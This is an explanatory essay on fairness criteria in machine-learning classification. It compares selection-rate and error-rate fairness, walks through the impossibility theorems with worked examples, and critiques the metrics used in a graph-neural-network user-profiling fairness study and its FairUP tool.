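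Adjustments like this use each person's group when making a decision, so they involve disparate treatment. They can also treat almost identical people differently. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to sudden jumps in the adjusted probabilities. On the COMPAS data, the method of Hardt and colleagues brought both gaps to within 0.01 of zero, but accuracy fell to 0.645.

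Hardt and colleagues make two arguments for their criterion. Unlike statistical parity, it always allows a perfect classifier. It also gives decision makers a reason to improve their predictions, because a bank that predicts poorly for one group can no longer let all the resulting harm fall on that group.

### Unequal errors under one threshold

In 2019 Idaho legislators proposed a bill, which did not pass, requiring the risk tools that courts use before trial to have equal error rates across groups. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) cite the bill as an example of a mistaken requirement. They argue that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so the rates can differ even when the decision maker holds everyone to the same standard.

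Two groups can have different false positive rates (FPRs) even if a judge knows every defendant's exact probability of reoffending and applies the same rule to everyone, detaining those above 50%. Suppose Group 1 has 100 defendants, half with a risk of 10% and half with a risk of 60%. The judge detains the 50 high-risk people, 20 of whom would not have reoffended. In the whole group, 65 people would not have reoffended, so the FPR is 20 / 65, or 0.31. Group 2 also has 100 defendants, but 80 have a risk of 10% and only 20 have a risk of 60%. Of the 20 people detained, 8 would not have reoffended. In the whole group, 80 would not have, so the FPR is 8 / 80, or 0.10.

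Groups with equal base rates can still have different FPRs. If a third group had 100 defendants with a risk of 35% each, its average risk would equal group 1's, but the judge would detain none of them and the FPR would be zero. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), an earlier paper by Corbett-Davies and others, shows the same effect with simulated data.

Error rates can differ between groups even when a decision maker applies the same threshold to everyone, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a threshold is fair depends on how the decision maker treats people close to it, but an error rate also reflects how many people are far from it. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem could distort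 results in practice. Zafar and colleagues say that different rates of weapon discovery for different races would be disparate mistreatment, but such a difference can arise even if police require the same level of suspicion for everyone.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a blood test for diabetes, which is worth having if the expected benefit of early treatment exceeds the cost and trouble of the test. If treatment is worth 50 times as much as the test costs, everyone with a risk of at least 2% should be tested. They estimated risks from a survey of about 15,000 US adults and applied a threshold of 1.5%. The FPR was 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans, because more of the Asian Americans without diabetes had a risk above the threshold. Equalising the rates would mean testing some people whose risk is too low to justify it, leaving out others whose risk is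 high enough, or both. They also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy has neither equal selection rates nor equal FPRs.

In the 2018 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel applied the argument to the Broward County data. They predicted rearrest for violent crime and assumed that the best policy was to detain everyone with a risk above 25%. Equalising the FPRs would then require a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its later statement that white defendants would face the stricter threshold fits only this order.) Some white defendants with a risk below 25% would go to jail, and some black defendants with a risk above 25% would go free and might harm people in their own communities.

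Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the claim that requiring equal error rates encourages better prediction. The model ranked black defendants by risk about as well as white defendants, so a lack of information about black defendants did not explain their higher false positive rate. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse, that group's false positive rate fell, but it matched the white defendants' rate only when the predictions were barely better than chance. A developer could therefore satisfy the requirement by discarding information.

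### What else to check, and what error rates are still good for

If unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, an evaluator could look at the thresholds directly, since an algorithm's thresholds, unlike a police officer's, are open to inspection. The scores also need to be calibrated, meaning that people with the same score turn out positive equally often in each group. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning: against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness* that using miscalibrated scores amounts to setting different thresholds for different groups.

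This is a problem for the rule against disparate treatment. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues removed race from the diabetes model, it underestimated the risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. A nominal threshold of 1.5% was in effect 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Ignoring race held the groups to different standards, and including it in the model corrected this.

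Calibration is not enough either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants, so it scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that in ordinary hiring we do not assume that a lack of calibration is unfair, and sees no obvious reason to judge algorithms differently.

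Several writers still give error rates a more modest role. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, such as biased data, but is not itself unfair. Zafar and colleagues' unconstrained classifier, for example, made about one false positive for every false negative among black defendants, and fewer than one for every two among white defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Babic and Johnson King (2025) likewise treat such a difference as initial evidence that a decision maker does not care equally about both groups. Lazar and Stone (2023) ask whether a model is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and whether the developer could improve it without unreasonable harm to predictions for others. Making predictions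 worse for the better-off group would not satisfy their test, so it avoids one of the problems with strict equality.

The disagreement continues in recent work. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) sides largely with the critics. It argues that a model that performs as well as possible for every group will not generally perform equally well for all of them, and recommends combining comparisons between groups with tests that control for differences in the data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) counters that what matters is actual crime, which rearrest only estimates, so a fairness adjustment could make predictions more accurate where arrests are racially biased.

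*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-detection models. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no reason to think that cancer was harder to predict in one racial group. When they learned that models trained separately on each group had different accuracies, they tended to rate a joint model as fairer if it preserved the difference. This suggests that people's judgements depend on why a gap exists. However, the study recruited mainly through computing and student networks, and it asked about overall accuracy rather than false positives.

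The argument for a single threshold is most convincing in the diabetes example, where the person who takes an unnecessary test is also the person whom screening is meant to protect. In bail decisions, however, a defendant who would not have reoffended gains nothing from detention. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that victims of violent crime usually know the offender, so the defendant's community gets much of the benefit. That may justify the policy to the community, but it is a weak justification to the detained defendant. The FPR measures how often defendants who would not have reoffended are detained in each group, and a high FPR can be a serious harm even when the threshold is the same for everyone. A court could reduce it by raising the threshold for all defendants or by finding better predictors, whereas a rule that only required equal FPRs could also be met by jailing more white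 defendants who would not have reoffended.

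## Why a classifier can pass one test and fail the other

A group's selection rate depends on both its base rate and the classifier's error rates for that group. When two groups have different base rates, a classifier that equalizes either their error rates or their selection rates will normally leave the other unequal.

### From error rates to selection rates

Some of the users who receive the online shop's offers are high spenders, and the rest are mistakes. The high spenders among them make up a share of the group equal to the TPR times the base rate. The mistakes make up a share equal to the FPR times the proportion of users who are not high spenders. Adding the two gives:

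selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves:

selection gap = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use this result to prove that a classifier with equal TPRs and equal FPRs can also have equal selection rates only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case the predictions are worthless, because a high spender is no more likely to get an offer than anyone else. Their example is a hypothetical bank whose classifier picks 30% of the mortgage applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both age groups. Its selection rates and error rates are equal across the groups, but it is no better than choosing applicants at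 random.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a similar result about a classifier's input features. When base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the features, both overall and within each true class, also removes everything that helps predict the outcome.

Classifier 1 in the table below is the shop's original model, whose results for group A appeared in the first confusion matrix. Its TPR and FPR are the same in group B. Classifier 2 sends the same number of offers to each group, which the shop could arrange by raising the cutoff score for group A and lowering it for group B. Each group still has 1,000 users, with 600 high spenders in group A and 300 in group B.

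| | Classifier 1: A | Classifier 1: B | Classifier 2: A | Classifier 2: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 480 | 240 | 450 | 270 |
| False positives | 80 | 140 | 20 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| False discovery rate | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Classifier 1 has the same FPR and FNR in both groups, but it selects them at different rates because their base rates differ. The selection gap is 0.18, which is the base-rate gap of 0.30 multiplied by 0.60, the difference between the TPR and the FPR. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.68, so the classifier has disparate impact. It also has disparate mistreatment when measured by false discovery rate, because 37% of the offers in group B go to people who are not high spenders, compared with 14% in group A.

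Classifier 2 has no disparate impact. But high spenders in group A are two and a half times as likely to miss out on an offer as high spenders in group B, and users who are not high spenders are far more likely to get an offer if they are in group B.

The two classifiers have the same totals across both groups. Each sends 940 offers, 720 of them to high spenders, and misclassifies 400 of the 2,000 users. The shop would have to split its results by group to tell the classifiers apart.

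The conflict is weaker if the shop cares about only one kind of mistake. Suppose Classifier 1 also sent offers to 180 more users in group B who are not high spenders. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 0.56 and a TPR of 0.80, which satisfies both statistical parity and equal opportunity, but group B's FPR would rise from 0.20 to 0.46. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) describes a school that might reasonably want this combination. The school offers tutoring to students at risk of failing, and would like to help privileged and underprivileged students equally often without overlooking those who badly need it. It may be willing to tutor some students who would have passed anyway.

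### The impossibility results

The false discovery rates in the table point to a second conflict, this time among the error rates themselves. It came to light through the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected to the tool's unequal error rates, and its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool had about the same precision for black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when base rates differ, equal precision makes unequal error rates unavoidable. The proof takes three steps:

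1. True positives make up a share of the group equal to the base rate times (1 − FNR).
2. For every true positive, there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the false positives as a share of the whole group. Dividing by (1 − base rate) turns that into a share of everyone who truly belongs to the negative class, which is the FPR.

The result is an equation that every classifier obeys:

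FPR = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their FPRs must differ. To match group A's precision of 0.86 in group B while keeping the FNR at 0.20, Classifier 1 could make only 40 false positives there instead of 140. Group B's FPR would then be 0.06, compared with 0.20 for group A.

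There is an exception if the classifier never makes a false positive. Precision is then 1 and the FPR is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates, and the FNRs can be equal too. (The false omission rates would still differ unless the classifier made no mistakes at all.)

A developer who cannot avoid the conflict has to decide which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the FPRs while keeping COMPAS's precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that giving up equal precision may sometimes be better, for example by using different cutoffs for different groups.

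Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% belong to the positive class, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who truly belong to the positive class have the same average score in both groups.
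- Balance for the negative class: people who truly belong to the negative class have the same average score in both groups.

In advertising, for instance, balance for the positive class means that women who want to see a football advert get the same average score as men who want to see it. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

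The reason is an equation similar to the selection-rate equation. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who truly belong to the positive class, and y the average score of those who truly belong to the negative class. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). The two balance conditions make the right-hand side the same for both groups, but the left-hand side differs if their base rates differ. In that case, calibration and both balance conditions can hold together only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies whether an algorithm or a human judge produces the scores.

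Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that these results mean an imperfect classifier cannot avoid all five versions of disparate mistreatment when base rates differ. Their classifier C3 avoided all five because the same share of men and women, two out of three, were armed.

### What approximate fairness permits

The theorems concern exact equality, which few evaluators demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" can allow sizable gaps. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise finds that the conflict weakens smoothly as the constraints loosen.

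In the shop, suppose that selection rates, TPRs and FPRs may each differ between the groups by up to five percentage points. The selection-rate gap shrinks most if group B's TPR and FPR are both five points higher than group A's, which raises group B's selection rate by five points. The selection rates may still differ by another five points, so the tolerances can cover a gap of 10 points, but Classifier 1's gap is 18. A classifier with the same 60-point difference between TPR and FPR could meet all three tolerances only if the base rates were within about 17 points of each other, and the shop's are 30 points apart.

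Bell and colleagues did a more general calculation for FPR, FNR and precision. They counted the combinations of rates that kept each measure within five percentage points across groups, and found that many remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They also looked for examples in five real datasets. For each prediction task, they fixed how many people to select, required 30% of the selections to be wrong, and used a solver to search for a set of people that met the fairness constraints.

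The results depended heavily on the base rates. For predicting employment in New York, where the rates for men and women were about four points apart, a fair set existed at every size they tried. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates for rural and urban students were 18 points apart, no fair set existed. In a diabetes dataset from Bangladesh, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men were in the positive class, a fair set existed only if it contained between 5% and 10% of the patients.

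However, the solver knew everyone's true outcome, so the experiment shows only that fair selections exist, not that a classifier could find them from the features it has. It still shows that the impossibility results are a poor reason to ignore a second measure when base rates are close.

### Choosing by the quality of the labels

If a classifier cannot pass both tests, an evaluator has to decide which failure matters more. Zafar and colleagues base the choice on the labels, which are the recorded classes used to check the predictions. Comparing error rates allows groups to have different selection rates when correct labels justify the difference, but it can miss bias in the labels themselves. On this view, evaluators should compare error rates when they trust the labels and selection rates when they don't.

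Later results support the second half of the rule. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) found that even small biases in arrest records, used as a stand-in for offences, could cast doubt on the conclusions of a fairness assessment. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a lender with biased repayment labels. Most methods that adjust a trained model's decisions failed to achieve any form of group fairness, but enforcing equal selection rates worked, as did leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model.

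Missing labels raise a similar problem. A lender that sees repayment only for the people it accepted has to guess the other applicants' labels before it can calculate error rates for everyone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to make these guesses, so the fairness estimate depends on how good that model is.

*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) disputes this rule and defends equalized odds as the better criterion overall, arguing that considering people's true labels is itself a safeguard for fairness. This argument is persuasive when the labels are accurate, but it does not help an evaluator whose labels are only past judgements.

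The rule is also too coarse, because some error rates can be equalized even when the labels are biased in certain ways. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) considers data in which past decision makers wrongly recorded some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. It shows that if a classifier is trained on such data to have equal selection rates or equal TPRs, those rates remain equal when judged by the correct labels, whereas FPRs equalized in the same way do not.

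Suppose the shop's sales records wrongly list 100 of group B's 300 high spenders as ordinary customers, and the errors are unrelated to Classifier 1's scores. Classifier 1 selects 160 of the 200 people still recorded as high spenders, so the TPR remains 0.80. But the 800 people recorded as ordinary customers include 100 high spenders, 80 of whom Classifier 1 selects. This raises the apparent FPR from 0.20 to 220 / 800, or about 0.28. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the groups' FPRs differ.

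This works only if the recording errors are equally common among the high spenders whom the classifier selects and those it misses. If the records had instead left out the 60 high spenders whom Classifier 1 missed, its TPR would appear to be 1.00. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the labels contain errors and how those errors are distributed.

### Labels that past treatment helped to produce

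A label can be accurate and still be a bad basis for judging fairness. Suppose 300 users in each group would spend heavily without encouragement. Last year the shop sent premium offers to 600 of the other users in group A and to nobody in group B. Half of those 600 became high spenders because of the offers. Group A now has 600 high spenders and group B has 300, which are the base rates used throughout the shop example.

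The sales records are correct, so error rates are the better measure under the rule. Classifier 1 seems fair by that measure because its FPR and FNR are equal across groups. But it would send 560 offers to group A and 380 to group B, continuing a difference that the shop created. Whether to trust a label therefore depends both on whether the record is correct and on whether the outcome would have been the same without the earlier treatment.

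Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make a broader version of this objection in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if it takes the existing distribution of outcomes as its baseline, as a comparison of error rates does. Metrics that don't, such as a comparison of selection rates, are "bias transforming". One of their examples is the algorithm that predicted exam grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams. It fitted students' grades to their schools' past results, so strong students at schools with weak results received lower marks than they deserved. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people, partly because European law may require a justification for the inequality that bias-preserving metrics leave in place.

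The shop can see the difference in offers from the selection rates, but not its cause. The rates would be just as unequal if group A had always contained twice as many high spenders. To find the cause, the shop could withhold offers from a random sample of users and see how many still spent heavily, or it could use spending from before anyone received an offer. Developers of criminal risk tools also look for better labels. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that these developers often predict arrests for violent crime, because racial bias seems to affect those arrests less than arrests for minor offences.

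Another option is to calculate error rates against what people would have done without the decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues list and criticise several fairness definitions of this kind. Last year's offers turned 300 users in group A into high spenders. If Classifier 1 selects these users at the same rate as other high spenders, it selects 240 of them. Together with its 80 original false positives, it then makes 320 offers to the 700 users in group A who would not have spent heavily on their own, a false positive rate of 0.46. The rate for group B is still 0.20, so the advantage that last year's offers gave group A now appears as an error-rate gap.

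A decision maker can also change the base rates, which alters the impossibility results. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who respond to the rewards attached to a classification. By offering different rewards to different groups, the decision maker can make their base rates equal, and equal error rates and equal precision are then compatible. For the shop, this could mean giving group B larger discounts until the same share of each group were high spenders. The theorem would then no longer apply, but the shop would be treating the groups unequally in its discounts.

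### Reporting both, or aiming at neither

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports gaps in both selection rates and error rates for all eight of its evaluations, because a single metric can hide the trade-off that matters most to practitioners. It also describes a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to make the base rates equal. Equalising base rates in a dataset does not equalise them among the people it describes. The resampling seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study.

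*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) likewise argues that developers can benefit from keeping several metrics even when no model can satisfy them all exactly. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, add that evaluators should compare base rates before relying on statistical parity. Their concern is partly practical, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires a check on whether profiling selects groups in proportion to their share of the population. They prove that this check is equivalent to statistical parity.

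Corbett-Davies and colleagues reject both equal selection rates and equal error rates as design targets. They see the impossibility theorems mainly as conflicts between flawed criteria, which leaves open whether some better idea of fairness is achievable. They want decision makers instead to state what they value and choose the policy that best achieves it. A college, for example, might want both a diverse class and a well-prepared one. They prove that under several common fairness definitions, the college would almost always end up with less of both than it could have. One definition would require it to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. They think the objection still holds when small differences between groups are allowed.

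A shop that chose its policy this way would still have to decide how much it matters to find the high spenders in each group and how much it matters to give each group a share of the offers. Classifiers 1 and 2 are equally accurate and send the same number of offers, so the shop would need the group rates to notice this choice.

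## How the two notions are measured in user profiling

Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2022), in *Do Graph Neural Networks Build Fair User Models?*, measured both disparate impact and disparate mistreatment in user profiling. They used four fairness metrics and counted three as measures of disparate impact, but two of those three measure errors, which changes what the results mean.

The study, whose full results are in Purificato's 2025 thesis, compared two GNNs, CatGCN and RHGN, on data from the retailers Alibaba and JD. Each model predicted users' gender from their shopping behaviour, and the study compared the predictions for two age groups. In the JD data, the groups were users under and over 35. Alibaba identifies its age bands only by code, so the ages in its two groups are unknown. *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) later switched the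 target from gender to spending level, which the online shop predicts.

### How the two models build a profile

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Relation-aware Heterogeneous Graph for User Profiling*, designed RHGN to distinguish between types of link. A click on a product is usually a weaker sign of interest than a purchase, but earlier models recorded only whether a user and a product were linked. RHGN builds a profile in these steps:

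1. It converts the list of numbers that represents each linked product into a "message", using different trained weights for clicks and purchases.
2. It scores how relevant each product is to the user, again with different weights for each type of link, and scales the scores so that they add up to one. This is called attention.
3. It averages the messages, giving the higher-scoring ones more influence, transforms the result and adds it to the user's existing profile.
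4. It repeats the process, so that information from other users who clicked on the same products also reaches the profile.

When Yan and colleagues made RHGN treat all links between users and products alike, its accuracy in predicting gender on the JD data fell from 80.4% to 79.0%. Treating all product attributes alike, such as the different levels of product category, reduced it further, to 76.0%.

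CatGCN does more with the user's own features before it looks at the graph. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *CatGCN*, designed it for features that are categories, which in the 2022 study were the types of product a user had clicked on. The model represents each category as a list of numbers and combines the lists in two ways:

- For every pair of categories, it multiplies the two lists number by number, then adds up the results. This captures combinations. For example, Chen and colleagues say that being male and aged 20–25 is a better sign of a "digital enthusiast" than either trait alone.
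- It also mixes all the categories together to find the user's broader interests. A history of laptops, drones, running shoes and sportswear points to digital products and sport.

CatGCN then merges the two results into an initial profile and averages it with the profiles of linked users. The averaging has no trained weights and works much like the spreading stage of APPNP. The 2022 study linked users who had clicked on the same product.

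### The four formulas and the results

The authors calculated one quantity for each age group and took the absolute gap between the two. With ŷ for the predicted class, y for the true class and z for the age group, the quantities were:

- Statistical parity: P(ŷ = 1 | z), the selection rate.
- Equal opportunity: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z), the TPR.
- Overall accuracy equality: P(ŷ = 0 | y = 0, z) + P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z), the true negative rate plus the TPR. The true negative rate is one minus the FPR.
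- Treatment equality: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, z) / P(ŷ = 0 | y = 1, z), the FPR divided by the FNR.

The table shows the absolute gaps, averaged over ten runs, with the variation between runs after the ± sign.

| Data and model | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Overall accuracy equality | Treatment equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, CatGCN | 0.046 ± 0.019 | 0.147 ± 0.080 | 0.175 ± 0.109 | 0.068 ± 0.021 |
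| Alibaba, RHGN | 0.018 ± 0.013 | 0.133 ± 0.086 | 0.148 ± 0.101 | 0.017 ± 0.013 |
| JD, CatGCN | 0.033 ± 0.013 | 0.050 ± 0.017 | 0.062 ± 0.020 | 0.150 ± 0.066 |
| JD, RHGN | 0.009 ± 0.007 | 0.041 ± 0.017 | 0.054 ± 0.017 | 0.019 ± 0.015 |

RHGN has the smaller gap in every comparison. The authors drew three conclusions:

1. RHGN is fairer because it models several kinds of interaction, while CatGCN relies on simple links between users and products and amplifies discrimination.
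2. Both models still need debiasing before anyone can call their profiles fair.
3. A full assessment should include disparate mistreatment where the correctness of a decision is unclear or mistakes are costly, because disparate impact alone could mislead.

### Which notion does each formula measure?

The paper counts statistical parity, equal opportunity and overall accuracy equality as measures of disparate impact, and only treatment equality as a measure of disparate mistreatment, partly because neither model explicitly uses the sensitive attribute when it classifies people. That is a reason to think there is no disparate treatment, but it doesn't separate impact from mistreatment, since a model that ignores age can still make more mistakes about one age group.

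Only statistical parity measures disparate impact in the sense of Zafar and colleagues. Equal opportunity compares TPRs, which makes it equivalent to the FNR version of disparate mistreatment. The choice to assess disparate impact with equal opportunity has some precedent in earlier studies that Purificato cites. A gap in TPRs does mean that one group's qualified members get fewer positive predictions, but this is because the model makes more mistakes about them.

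The distinction matters most for RHGN on the Alibaba data. Under the user-profiling paper's classification, the model shows almost no disparate mistreatment, with a gap of 0.017, and its large TPR gap of 0.133 counts as disparate impact. Zafar and colleagues' definitions lead to the opposite conclusion. The model has little disparate impact, because it assigns the two age groups to the positive class at nearly the same rate, with a gap of 0.018. Its main problem is unequal errors, which are disparate mistreatment, because its FNRs differ by 13 percentage points.

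The FNR covers only users of the gender coded as positive. Focusing on one class makes sense in lending, where applicants want the loan, but neither gender is a favourable prediction. Mistakes about the other gender matter just as much, so reporting the FPR gap too would have been useful. FPRs appear only as part of the other two formulas.

Overall accuracy equality also measures errors, but its formula adds the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which does not give overall accuracy. The sum can be as high as 2, and it doesn't account for how many people are in each true class, as accuracy does. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are high spenders, and a shop's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.70 in both groups. The sum is 1.60 for each group, so the gap is zero, but the accuracy is 0.82 for group A and 0.76 for group B.

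Opposite differences between groups can also cancel out in the sum. If one group has a TPR of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.70, and the other has 0.70 and 0.90, the gap is again zero, although both error rates differ by 20 points. The sums can also differ when overall error rates are nearly equal. In Zafar and colleagues' unconstrained COMPAS classifier, the overall error rates for black and white defendants were within about one point of each other, but the sums are 1.34 and 1.22, a gap of 0.12.

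Two 2023 papers on this work, an overview by Purificato and colleagues and a description of the software tool FairUP, also print the gap formula with a plus sign instead of a minus. With the plus sign, two groups with identical rates of 0.80 would have a gap of 1.6 instead of zero. This was probably a misprint, because the thesis has the correct formula and the gaps in the 2022 results are much too small to have come from the faulty one.

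### The problem with a ratio of errors

Treatment equality is the only formula used for disparate mistreatment, but it can miss very large differences in error rates. Suppose a model has an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.10 for one group, and an FPR of 0.30 and an FNR of 0.60 for the other. Both error rates are six times as high for the second group, but the ratio of FPR to FNR is 0.50 for each group, so the gap is zero.

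Purificato describes the metric as requiring both groups to have the same FNR and the same FPR. That requirement is equalized odds, which this example fails. If both groups have the same error rates, the treatment equality gap is zero (unless the FNR is zero, which makes the ratio undefined), but groups with different error rates can also have a gap of zero.

Berk and colleagues, who introduced treatment equality in work on criminal risk assessment, defined it using the numbers of false negatives and false positives in each group, not their rates. The two versions can give opposite results. Classifier 1 in the online shop has an FPR and an FNR of 0.20 in both groups, so the ratio of rates is 1 in each group and the gap is zero. With counts, group A has 80 false positives and 120 false negatives, a ratio of 0.67, while group B has 140 false positives and 60 false negatives, a ratio of 2.33.

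The version with counts is closer to Hellman's idea that an unusual balance of mistakes can be a warning sign. It shows which kind of mistake is more common in each group, but it depends on both base rates and how well the classifier works. Neither version measures how often the classifier is wrong about a group.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret because it depends on which error rate is the denominator. If the FPR is half the FNR in one group and a quarter of it in the other, the gap is 0.25. Dividing the FNR by the FPR instead gives ratios of 2 and 4, so the same predictions have a gap of 2.

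This undermines part of the case for the third conclusion. The difference between CatGCN and RHGN was largest for treatment equality, at 0.051 on the Alibaba data and 0.131 on the JD data. The paper gives this as a reason to measure disparate mistreatment as well as disparate impact. But selection rates and TPRs cannot differ by more than 1, whereas a difference between two ratios has no upper limit. A larger number for treatment equality therefore does not mean that the models differ more in mistreatment than in impact. Measuring both is still useful because a model can pass one test and fail the other.

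### When correctness is in doubt

The profiling studies depart from Zafar and colleagues' rule, which favours error rates when the labels are reliable and selection rates when they are not. In their 2024 article, Purificato and colleagues say that disparate impact suits cases where it is "hard to define the validity of a decision" from past data, and that disparate mistreatment suits cases where it is "challenging to evaluate the correctness of a prediction". These conditions are nearly the same, and the article cites Zafar and colleagues for both.

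The advice on disparate impact matches what Zafar and colleagues wrote. The advice on disparate mistreatment is close to the opposite, because nobody can calculate a misclassification rate without knowing which predictions are wrong. The intended point may have been that evaluators should pay special attention to errors about groups whose members are hard to classify, which would be sensible. The further advice to measure mistreatment where errors do serious harm or harm some groups more than others holds up as long as the labels are good enough.

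In the 2022 study, the labels were the genders recorded in users' profiles. Some of those records may be wrong, but they are not past judgements by a biased decision maker, so under Zafar and colleagues' rule, error rates are the better comparison. Equal selection rates are also not an obvious goal here, because even a perfect model would produce unequal rates if the share of men differed between the age groups.

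Purificato's example of harm also involves errors. If a system often gets gender wrong in one age group, people in that group keep seeing adverts aimed at the opposite gender. Equal selection rates would not prevent this, because a model could label the right number of people in each age group as women and still mislabel individuals.

### Is RHGN fairer, and why?

RHGN's advantage in statistical parity and treatment equality is large compared with the variation between runs, but its advantage in the other two metrics could easily be chance. On the Alibaba data, the TPR gap was 0.147 for CatGCN and 0.133 for RHGN, and both figures varied by at least 0.08 between runs. The study therefore shows that RHGN's errors are more equal only by treatment equality, a ratio that can miss unequal errors.

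The explanation in the first conclusion is weaker still. RHGN was designed to treat clicks and purchases differently, but the study used only clicks as links between users and products, so that the two models would have comparable data. RHGN could still give some clicks more weight than others, but it had no purchases to weight differently from clicks. The experiments also didn't test the claim that CatGCN amplifies discrimination. Testing it would require running CatGCN with and without the component blamed for this.

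RHGN's gap in selection rates may also have been small partly because it predicted the more common gender too often. About 75% of the Alibaba users belonged to one gender, so a model that assigned everyone to it would be 75% accurate and have no gap in selection rates or TPRs. RHGN was not that extreme, but it was more accurate than CatGCN on both datasets (81.2% against 78.7% for Alibaba, and 73.5% against 72.1% for JD) while having lower F1-scores and AUCs, which are harder to raise simply by predicting the common class. This pattern can occur when a model predicts the more common gender too often.

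The second conclusion relies partly on a comparison with FairGNN, a model that Dai and Wang designed to make fairer predictions. FairGNN trains a classifier alongside an adversary, a second model that tries to guess each user's sensitive attribute from the profile. The classifier learns to build profiles that make this difficult. But the FairGNN scores come from Dai and Wang's paper, which tested the model on data about Pokec social network users and NBA players. Those scores involve different people and prediction tasks, so they cannot show what a fair model would achieve on shopping data.

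The recommendation to reduce bias is still reasonable for the Alibaba data, because a 13-point difference in how often a model misses people of one gender would need attention whatever FairGNN scored. It is less clearly reasonable for RHGN on the JD data, where the TPR gap was about four points.

### FairUP and current practice

*FairUP* (Abdelrazek, Purificato and colleagues, 2023) turns this analysis into a web tool that requires no coding. The user chooses a dataset, the class to predict and a sensitive attribute, then trains CatGCN, RHGN or FairGNN. FairUP reports accuracy alongside the same four absolute gaps, so it has the same problems with the formulas. Anyone who checks for disparate mistreatment using only its treatment equality score could miss large differences in error rates.

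FairUP can also check the data before training by dividing the share of positive labels in the disadvantaged group by the share in the advantaged group. A result below 80% counts as a violation. If the data fail, the user can resample them, give some records more weight, or edit the features to weaken their connection with the sensitive attribute. The tool uses a ratio for the data and a difference for the predictions, which makes it hard to see whether training reduced or increased an inequality.

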